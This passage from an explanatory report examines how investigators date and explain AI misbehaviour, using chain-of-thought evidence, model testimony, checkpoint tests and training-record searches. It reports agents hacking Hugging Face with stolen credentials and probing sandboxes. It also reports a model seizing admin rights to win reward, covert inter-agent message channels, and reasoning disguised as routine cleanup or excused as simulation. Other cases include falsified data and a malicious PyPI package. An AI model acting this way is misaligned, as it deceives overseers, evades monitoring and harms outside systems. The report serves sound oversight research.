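The compiler bug was especially hard to trace because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. The bug also existed before its effects appeared, because a workaround from December 2024 hid it until Anthropic removed the workaround in August.

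A rough calculation shows why behaviour alone would have dated the first fault badly. Suppose users mark 10% of ordinary answers as bad, but 50% of answers from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall share of bad marks rises by only 0.32 percentage points. If $p$ is the usual share and $d$ the rise, then making the rise twice as large as its standard error takes about

$$n = \frac{8p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

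rated answers from before the change and the same number from after it. Here $n$ is about 70,000. With 16% of requests affected, the rise is 6.4 points and about 180 ratings are enough. Investigators relying on ratings would therefore probably have dated the fault to the end of August, when it became common, and not to 5 August, when it began.

A release record can be far more precise. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic dated one fault in Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, and blamed a new version of its serving software. Finding the right entry still took time. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, Anthropic announced on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, that it had identified the root causes.

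### Grok's changed instructions

xAI has repeatedly blamed misbehaviour by Grok on changes to the chatbot's instructions. It dated the prompt change behind the "white genocide" replies of May 2025 to about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces. The change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. California was on daylight time in May, so "PST" was probably a slip. Read literally, it means 11:15 UTC, but if xAI meant local time, the change came at 10:15 UTC.

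By the time xAI explained Grok's behaviour, the record of that behaviour was already incomplete. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. An outsider who started collecting replies the next day could have missed the earliest ones, but xAI's change record didn't depend on the replies.

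However, the exact time of a change does not show why someone made it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's statement that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction that made Grok disregard certain sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). After the May incident, xAI began to publish Grok's prompts.

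In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July had added obsolete instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI held responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

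Someone who read only the current published prompt would probably not have known about the obsolete instructions, because the update added them unexpectedly. A useful record has to contain the full text the model received.

Sources also gave rival explanations for Grok's behaviour. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a change to the public prompt over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on the morning of 8 July that new instructions also told Grok to assume some information from the media was biased. But Musk, who owns xAI, said in a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025) that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the prompt, and that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model.

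The timing favours the update of 7 July, since the posts followed within hours, but it doesn't exclude the other possible causes. The weekend change may have made Grok more responsive to the obsolete lines. Musk's account and xAI's could also both be true if the instructions triggered a tendency that was already in the weights. In that case, xAI dated the trigger to within minutes but didn't establish when the tendency began. Its statement says which lines mattered but not how often Grok misbehaved with and without them, which would help to show how much each cause contributed.

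### Cases from 2026

In spring 2026 users again complained of worse work, this time from Claude Code, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug made Claude Code clear it at every later turn until 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, and it withdrew the instruction four days later.

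Staff did not find the second fault in their tests at first, partly because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most sessions. Anthropic found the effect of the third change by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's account well, but nobody could have used them to tell the causes apart, because a lower reasoning setting and the loss of earlier reasoning could both make an agent act with less thought.

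The bug that cleared reasoning could also mislead a post-mortem of a harmful act. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had chosen its earlier steps. If the office agent had noted in its reasoning that a folder was off limits, a similar bug could have removed the note before the agent deleted the folder. A transcript that preserved the note would make the deletion look like deliberate disobedience. Investigators would need to see what the software sent to the model at that step.

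Settings can also turn a small mistake into serious damage. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computer, with no sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine the location of the user's home folder so that it could work in a temporary one, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The model caused the error, but the deletion went through because the user's settings left no safeguard to stop it.

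A change in settings can draw attention away from an older cause. In April 2026 the instructions for a new ChatGPT model included a line against mentioning goblins unless they were clearly relevant. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that OpenAI added the line to suppress a habit it had first noticed the previous November. The company linked the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Training had rewarded playful answers, and some users noticed goblins in newer models even without that personality. A record of the settings would show when OpenAI introduced the personality and when it added the line about goblins, but dating the habit would require evidence from training.

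## Can the system's own reasoning or testimony date and explain the behaviour?

Server logs and settings can show what an agent did and under what conditions, but not what it was trying to achieve. Investigators can look for evidence of its aims in the chain of thought the model wrote during the episode and in the answers it gives when they question it afterwards. The chain of thought is usually better evidence, because the model wrote it before anyone knew how the episode would end.

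### What the agents wrote during the attack

In the Hugging Face case, the chains of thought helped show whether the agents mistook the attack for part of their task, which could not be determined from the logs. Wijk and colleagues had AI classifiers check between 10 and 30 transcripts for this. Agents often wrote that their own or other agents' behaviour was unintended, and the researchers saw none that took the hacking to be part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but carried on, after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

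If knowingly violating the user's intent counts as misalignment, these agents were misaligned and not merely mistaken. The sample is too small to show how many of the 700 attackers were misaligned in this sense.

Written objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent declined to join the attack. Another, which held a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines, left them alone but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked on the message board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. These cases are some evidence that the reasoning guided the agents' actions.

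The researchers also had AI analysts tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the peak hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
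| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Hugging Face's inference that the agents wanted to steal solutions was therefore more incomplete than wrong. The researchers did not have time to check the tags closely, so the gap between 97 and 89 shouldn't carry much weight.

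A stated reason also does not establish the mechanism behind the behaviour. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers, but did not explain where this inclination came from. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the inclination. Nobody could confirm this from the transcripts, and the question was outside the inquiry's scope.

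### Dating an idea

A chain of thought can date an idea that left no trace in an agent's actions. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, the agent that founded the main message board came across a dataset on Hugging Face that it could not open without approval. It wrote in its reasoning that it might ask the board for Hugging Face credentials, and then did so. Another agent took up the search and found working credentials the next day, and the first internal data left Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on 11 July. The reasoning therefore dates the start of the search that led to the attack to nearly 45 hours before the first data left. An investigator dating the plan to break in would have to look later, because a request for credentials is not yet such a plan.

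Reasoning can also show whether a behaviour spread by copying or began several times. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a directory on the board as a personal mailbox, and about five hours later a second agent did the same. Wijk and colleagues believe the second agent had the idea independently, because it wrote that the board had become too crowded and that it might introduce a new convention. From the directory names alone, its mailbox looks like a copy. A later agent did copy the idea, writing that it was adopting the convention after inspecting someone else's mailbox. The difference matters for onset because copying needs only one origin, while repeated invention points to a shared tendency or shared circumstances.

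The agents were less reliable about events outside their own episodes. The founder of the main board wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that they were following the founder's example. After Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, one of them attributed the resulting error to an overloaded service and decided to wait. A chain of thought is evidence of what the agent believed, and investigators have to check those beliefs against other records.

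The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased other extracts and marked where they were unsure what the agent had meant. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a processed version of a model's reasoning can lose its hesitations and self-corrections, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

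### Does the text match the computation?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They can seldom observe that computation directly, so they usually look for inconsistencies. In the hint experiment that Summerfield and colleagues cite, for example, the models' reasoning usually left out a hint that had changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) also studies what written reasoning leaves out.

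The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions and left the models' reasoning untouched. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. For instance, it might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

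Even a faithful chain of thought helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because they omit key factors. Li and colleagues tested how well AI models judge another model's reasoning. They gave a jury of three models some computer code, the other model's reasoning about the code's security flaws, its answer and the reference answer, and asked the jury to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the three models under review, the jury's labels matched those of human experts in 42% of cases, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched in 53%.

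Across all three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, it unanimously accepted a confident account of a memory error that could not have happened. Post-mortems that rely on AI readers, as the Hugging Face inquiries did, run the same risk of accepting a fluent but false explanation.

### Newer models reveal less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect properties of its behaviour from its written reasoning, was substantially lower than in earlier models. Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence. Astra also more often wrote little or no reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

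In several tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length. It remained in two tests, including one on destructive actions. In these two, a change the testers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change. An investigator who read only that justification would be misled about the cause. In coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra often described its workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way around the restriction. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

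Astra can also control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Its chain of thought described a sunlit desk with a ceramic mug on it, and it still gave the correct answer.

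OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra better behaved than Sol overall. An investigator's narrower concern is whether records from different models are comparable. If a company switched its agents from Sol to Astra in September, they might write down fewer plans even if their conduct stayed the same. A monthly count of written plans could then wrongly suggest that a problem had ended.

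Other developers report similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that Anthropic has raised such concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though it describes the reasoning as still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring:

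1. The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
2. People can read it.
3. It reflects the actual computation.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour in it.
5. It adds something to what the actions already show.

None of the three developers reports an indicator for every condition, so an outside investigator may not know how far to trust a given model's reasoning.

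The first condition may become harder to meet. The press has reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this, but it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow Astra's example and take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

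### Why a written plan counts for more than a missing one

An explicit plan in a chain of thought is strong evidence that the model considered the plan. The absence of one is usually weak evidence that it had none. Let $v$ be the chance that an agent with a plan writes it down, and $f$ the chance that an agent without one writes something that looks like a plan. Finding a written plan multiplies the odds that there was one by

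$$\frac{v}{f},$$

and finding none multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-v}{1-f}.$$

Suppose investigators start at even odds that the agent had a plan. Suppose also that an agent with a plan writes it down 25% of the time ($v$), and that an agent without one writes something that reads like a plan 1% of the time ($f$). Finding a written plan then raises the probability that the agent had one from 50% to about 96%, while finding none lowers it only to about 43%.

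These figures are illustrative, and $v$ depends heavily on the task. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so if a task is too complicated to do without written reasoning, that reasoning should be visible in the transcript. If $v$ is 95%, silence lowers the probability to about 5%, and investigators with complete transcripts could be fairly confident that an agent which never mentioned a long, multi-stage break-in had not planned one. But emptying a folder takes a single command, so if the invented office agent wrote nothing before it did so on 6 May, its silence would be weak evidence about whether it had registered the limit. OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so such silences will become even less informative.

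A written plan is also limited evidence, since a model may not act on what it considers, or may act for a reason other than the one it gives. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to provoke misconduct, Astra considered the exercise's scope in every chain of thought, yet often attacked targets outside it. It also frequently wrote that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do outside one. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds. A statement in the chain of thought that the environment is simulated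 could therefore be a correct judgement, an honest mistake or an excuse.

### Why a model cannot remember what it did

Investigators might also ask the model why it acted as it did. Suppose that on 24 June the firm opens a new session with the office agent and asks why it deleted the contracts. The model's weights have not changed since March, so they hold no record of the deletion the day before. Unless the firm saved notes for the model or supplies the transcript, the new session contains nothing about the deletion except the question. The model will probably still give a plausible answer, because its training taught it to produce plausible text.

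A system given the transcript of the episode can work out an explanation that fits it, as an outside reader would. The system may have one advantage over that reader. If its weights are the same and the transcript is complete, including the original instructions and raw reasoning, it will recompute much the same internal states as it had during the episode. A summary of the transcript would not recreate them. Even with the complete transcript, the system may not be able to report on those states.

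In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could not question the internal research model, which had driven most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not access the model either. All the evidence about the agents' reasons therefore comes from what they wrote at the time.

### Can models report on their own internal states?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a change made to their activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. He recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text, which left a pattern representing "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In the published example,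 Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

The best models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, noticed the planted concept about 20% of the time when he added the pattern at the right place and strength. He calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may have made up other details of their reports. Noticing a planted concept is also much simpler for a model than explaining why it deleted a folder.

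Later experiments show that whether a model detects an injected concept depends on the concept and on how researchers ask. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts, and the model detected 242 of them in at least 32% of trials. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a smaller model that normally denied any injection, although its internal activations contained clear signs of one. When the researchers showed it a document beforehand arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's denial in an interview is therefore weak evidence, and investigators should record the exact wording of their questions.

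Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a model can sincerely claim to have intended something it did not do. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he repeated the test but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. The result suggests that the model consults its earlier internal states, but that its account of its intentions can be false when those states are misleading.

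Investigators can run a simpler check of this kind without access to activations. They insert an action the model never took into a copy of the transcript and ask the model to explain it. If the model explains the invented action as fluently as the real one, its explanations are weak evidence of why it acted.

Models also sometimes give false accounts of their conduct even when the truth is available to them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them. Astra's low rate is encouraging, but an investigation would be about those rare episodes, and in them the model's own account was sometimes misleading.

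OpenAI names "confessions", in which a model is trained to report its own misconduct honestly, as one method that might supplement or replace monitoring its written reasoning. To reward honest reports, a developer needs cases in which it already knows what the model did, so success in training doesn't guarantee honesty about misconduct that nobody has found. A confession can also cover only what the model is able to report, which Lindsey's results suggest is limited.

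### Testimony as a source of leads

Unreliable testimony can still be useful, because investigators can check any file, message or other agent mentioned in it, and a wrong lead wastes only some of their time. In the Hugging Face case, one agent's reasoning from 26 June described a message board that agents were using to help one another. According to OpenAI, its move to a fresh server on 6 July wiped the board's messages, so the outside researchers could not have found them in the server copy they received.

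But that lead came from reasoning written at the time. When a later instance of a model explains an episode from its transcript, the explanation will naturally agree with the transcript, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. A later instance of the office agent might say that it deleted the contracts because the index agent had called them duplicates. The logs show that the office agent read that reply before deleting them, but the later instance would have found the reply in the transcript whether or not it had influenced the deletion.

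Questions about what a model tends to do are more promising. Lindsey cites earlier studies in which models showed some ability to predict their own behaviour and identify tendencies learned in training. Investigators could ask the office agent what it would do if the drive were full and the only large folder lay outside the archive, instead of asking why it deleted the contracts. They could then put it in that situation many times and compare its answer with what it does.

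## Can investigators find when in training the tendency arose?

Asking the office agent what it would do in a situation, and then putting it in that situation, tests only the current model. To find out when a tendency arose, investigators have to run the same test on earlier checkpoints or search training records for early instances. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI searched its training records, and Anthropic used both methods. Both companies published trends but no date of onset.

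### Testing saved checkpoints

Investigators first build a task that offers the same opportunity to misbehave as the incident did, and decide what will count as misbehaviour. They then run the task the same number of times on each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), using the same scaffolding, instructions, tools and settings. Whoever scores the runs should not know which checkpoint produced them.

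The office agent could be tested on a task where the disk is full and it has access to another team's folder. If the checkpoint from 2 January deleted no files, the one from 9 January did, and the developer saved none in between, such tests can only show that the change happened during that week.

A developer with many checkpoints can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, so searching 64 checkpoints takes about six rounds. This search assumes that the tendency appeared once and stayed. If a model misbehaves, recovers and misbehaves again, as the models in *An Emergent Mirage* did, the search can end up in the wrong half.

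Training also makes a model more capable, which investigators can easily mistake for a change of inclination. Suppose an early checkpoint is so unskilled that it discovers the full disk in only 10 of 200 runs, and deletes the forbidden folder in one of those 10. A late checkpoint discovers the full disk in 180 of 200 runs and deletes the folder in 18. The overall rate has risen from 0.5% to 9%, yet each checkpoint deleted the folder in 10% of the runs in which it faced the choice. Starting every run when the disk fills up is better, because it gives the early checkpoint 200 decisions instead of 10.

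Another way to separate inclination from capability comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They wanted to know how far a model follows what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of the user or the developer. They took several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward a certain coding style, $f$, while another authority prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

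$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite}).$$

If one copy uses the style in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. Both copies started with the same abilities, so the gap has to come from the articles.

The gap trended upwards from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps stayed small and comparatively flat when the articles set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, which suggests that the upward trend was not just later checkpoints absorbing invented articles better. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Together, these results are good evidence that the method measures a real inclination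 and that the inclination grew during the o3 run, but they do not show when it began.

### Estimating the change point

Checkpoint tests produce a series of counts of bad outcomes, and investigators have to work out where in the series the change happened. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests on each of eight checkpoints and counts 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 9, 14 and 15 bad outcomes.

The simplest model assumes one rate before the change and another after it. If the change came after checkpoint $k$, let $x_A$ be the number of bad outcomes in the $n_A$ tests up to that point, and $x_B$ the number in the $n_B$ tests that follow. The best estimates of the two rates are $x_A/n_A$ and $x_B/n_B$. The log-likelihood measures how well these rates explain the counts:

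$$\ell(k) = x_A \ln\frac{x_A}{n_A} + (n_A - x_A)\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{x_A}{n_A}\right) + x_B \ln\frac{x_B}{n_B} + (n_B - x_B)\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{x_B}{n_B}\right).$$

A split after the fifth checkpoint leaves 7 bad outcomes in 1,000 tests before the change and 38 in 600 after it, which gives a log-likelihood of about −183.3. The other splits do worse:

| Change after checkpoint | Rate before | Rate after | Log units below the best split |
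|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.1% | 18.5 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 3.7% | 12.3 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 4.2% | 9.8 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.1% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.3% | 0 |
| 6 | 1.3% | 7.3% | 5.7 |
| 7 | 2.1% | 7.5% | 14.9 |

The counts are about 36 times as probable under the best split as under the next best, a difference of 3.6 log units. A model with no change is 21.7 log units worse than the best split. If there was one sudden change, it almost certainly came between the fifth and sixth checkpoints.

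The counts don't show that the change was sudden, however. Suppose instead that the odds of a bad outcome grew by a constant factor from each checkpoint to the next. If $p_i$ is the rate at checkpoint $i$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a + b\,i.$$

In the best fit, the odds grow by about 69% each time. This fit predicts 0.5, 0.9, 1.4, 2.4, 4.0, 6.7, 11.1 and 18.0 bad outcomes, close to the developer's counts. Its log-likelihood is 0.4 units higher than the best split's, even though it has two adjustable numbers and the split has three.

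If the tendency arose gradually, it has no single moment of onset. The rate passes 1% between the third and fourth checkpoints and 5% between the sixth and seventh, so the onset depends on the threshold. The developer could tell a gradual rise from a sudden change if it had saved another checkpoint halfway between the fifth and sixth. In 1,000 tests of that checkpoint, a gradual rise would produce about 26 bad outcomes. A sudden change would produce about 7 if it happened after the checkpoint, or about 63 if it happened before.

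These calculations treat the 200 tests as independent. If they are 20 tasks repeated ten times each, a single task that the sixth checkpoint usually gets wrong could account for all nine of its bad outcomes.

### Searching stored training episodes

A developer that kept its training episodes can also search them. It defines the behaviour, builds a classifier (usually a language model given instructions) to recognise it, and checks the classifier against human-labelled examples. It then runs the classifier on episodes from each part of the training run and plots the share flagged. People read the earliest flagged episodes and look up the scores those episodes received.

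The main advantage of searching the training records is that they include the grader's scores. Investigators can test a checkpoint to find out whether a tendency was present in January, but they need the records to learn that the grader gave full marks for a forbidden deletion in November. The search also doesn't require them to guess which situation would provoke the behaviour.

Its main weakness is that developers change the mix of tasks during training. If they add many tasks with broken tools in the third week, improvised workarounds will become more common that week whether or not the model has changed. Checkpoint tests avoid this problem because every checkpoint gets the same tasks.

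### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the stored reasoning, actions and final outputs from past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating rose over the runs that contributed to the incident, though most of it was ordinary cheating, such as looking up answers.

Out-of-bounds probing, in which an agent explores or exploits systems outside its task, also increased over one of the training runs behind the internal research model. It was especially common when tools or internet access the agent expected were missing or broken. In one case, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site with an update time of exactly noon on a certain date. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser ran with administrator rights. It used them to take control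 of the machine and change the time, and the grader gave it a positive reward.

As in the tasks that started the trouble in May and July, the agent could not complete this task by the intended route. This time, however, its workaround succeeded and earned a reward, while the known attempt of 8 May failed. An investigator tracing the tendency's origin should therefore give more weight to episodes like this one than to the first attack on the package server.

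OpenAI also found that, in rare cases, agents had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels. Some agents wrote notes into shared infrastructure as a form of memory or to test a system. Others found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and began to use the same place to collaborate. Training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI gives an invented but representative example in which an agent puts its answer to one test question into a web address and asks for the answer to another. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of legitimate training with a collaboration tool, where working with other agents was useful. That is plausible, but OpenAI reports no experiment that trained a model without the tool to see whether the habit still appeared.

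In the one training run that OpenAI measured, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common. Investigators who counted only the total would have missed this increase. The increase could partly reflect greater capability, though, because an agent that solves more tasks has more answers to pass on.

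The published graphs leave out much of what a reader would need to date these changes. Their captions do not identify the training run, and the report's text gives no calendar dates, rates or numbers of episodes to go with the curves. The graph of probing covers only "some part of training". If probing was already occurring where the graph begins, it started earlier in training. The graph of serious communication has an expanded vertical scale, so a steep curve may represent a small absolute increase.

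Longer episodes could also have produced some of the rise. In the ExploitGym evaluations, OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. An agent with a constant 1% chance of probing in each hour of work would probe in 1% of one-hour episodes and in about 5% of five-hour ones. If training taught the model to work for longer, the rate per episode would rise even if the rate per hour stayed the same. OpenAI does not say whether it adjusted for episode length.

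Task difficulty matters too. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A training run that gradually moved towards harder tasks would therefore probably show more probing.

OpenAI built its classifiers after the intrusion, when it knew what to look for. This made them better at finding earlier versions of the July behaviour, but also biased them. A classifier modelled on July's message boards will recognise precursors that look like message boards, and may miss earlier behaviour that taught the same lesson in a different form. It may also make ordinary events seem more significant than they were at the time. For example, a note that an agent left for itself counts as a precursor only because other agents later found such notes. OpenAI also reported that the overall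 rate of communication held steady, which is some reassurance that it did not report only the measures that rose.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of these trends. The company doesn't say whether the advisers who checked its main findings looked at the training data. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training, because the earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

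### When the two methods disagree

Anthropic used both methods in its September 2026 assessment of the incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing that its environment was a simulation. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify its actions. The company wanted to know where in training the biased reasoning came from.

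For the checkpoint tests, Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios that tempt a model to explain away a prohibition or signs that its target is real. It ran each scenario five times per checkpoint, and another model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. For the episode search, it used classifiers to find training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then violated it. The test scores below are approximate averages.

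| Model | Test score during reinforcement learning | Share of training episodes flagged (early, middle, late) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 5.2 midway, 4.1 at the end | 3.4%, 1.7%, 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | 4.4 early, 1.9 midway, 1.7 late | 2.7%, 2.5%, 2.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.9 early, 1.6 midway, 1.6 late | 2.5%, 2.4%, 2.5% |

Opus 5's test score fell by more than half, but its share of flagged episodes hardly changed, probably because the two methods measured different things. The most common behaviour in Mythos 5's flagged training episodes, at 42%, was arguing that the tests would not check for a violation. Anthropic found nothing in training nearly as severe as the PyPI incident, and says it is unclear how closely the mild and severe forms are related. A steady share of flagged episodes is therefore poor evidence that the tendency behind an incident stayed the same.

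Neither method showed when the tendency began. Mythos 5 already scored 5.2 midway through reinforcement learning, so the tendency was present by then. Older models, as far back as the Claude 4 series, averaged about 4.5 to 5.9. Investigators who had tested only checkpoints from the second half of Mythos 5's training would have seen the tendency weaken without learning when it began.

Anthropic also looked for episodes in which models excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying they were in a simulation. In certain computer-use tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. In one example, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The websites in these tasks were simulated, so the model was right. Anthropic suggests that training on so many simulations may bias a model towards assuming it is in one whenever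 it is unsure. If so, a model could learn this dangerous assumption from episodes in which it was correct, and investigators searching for false statements would miss those episodes.

Since the flagged rates did not increase during training, Anthropic thinks its training tasks were not directly encouraging biased reasoning. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because rewards too weak or too rare to increase a habit might still keep it from disappearing.

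Comparing checkpoints gave clearer evidence of why the tendency survived. Anthropic compared two ways of continuing training from the midway checkpoint of Mythos 5. One included more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting this. With that training, the average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. The tendency existed before this omission, but the omission helps to explain why so much of it remained.

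### Experiments in which the cause is known

In a real incident, nobody knows when the tendency actually arose, so investigators can't check their estimates. Researchers can instead test their methods on models whose training they control. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

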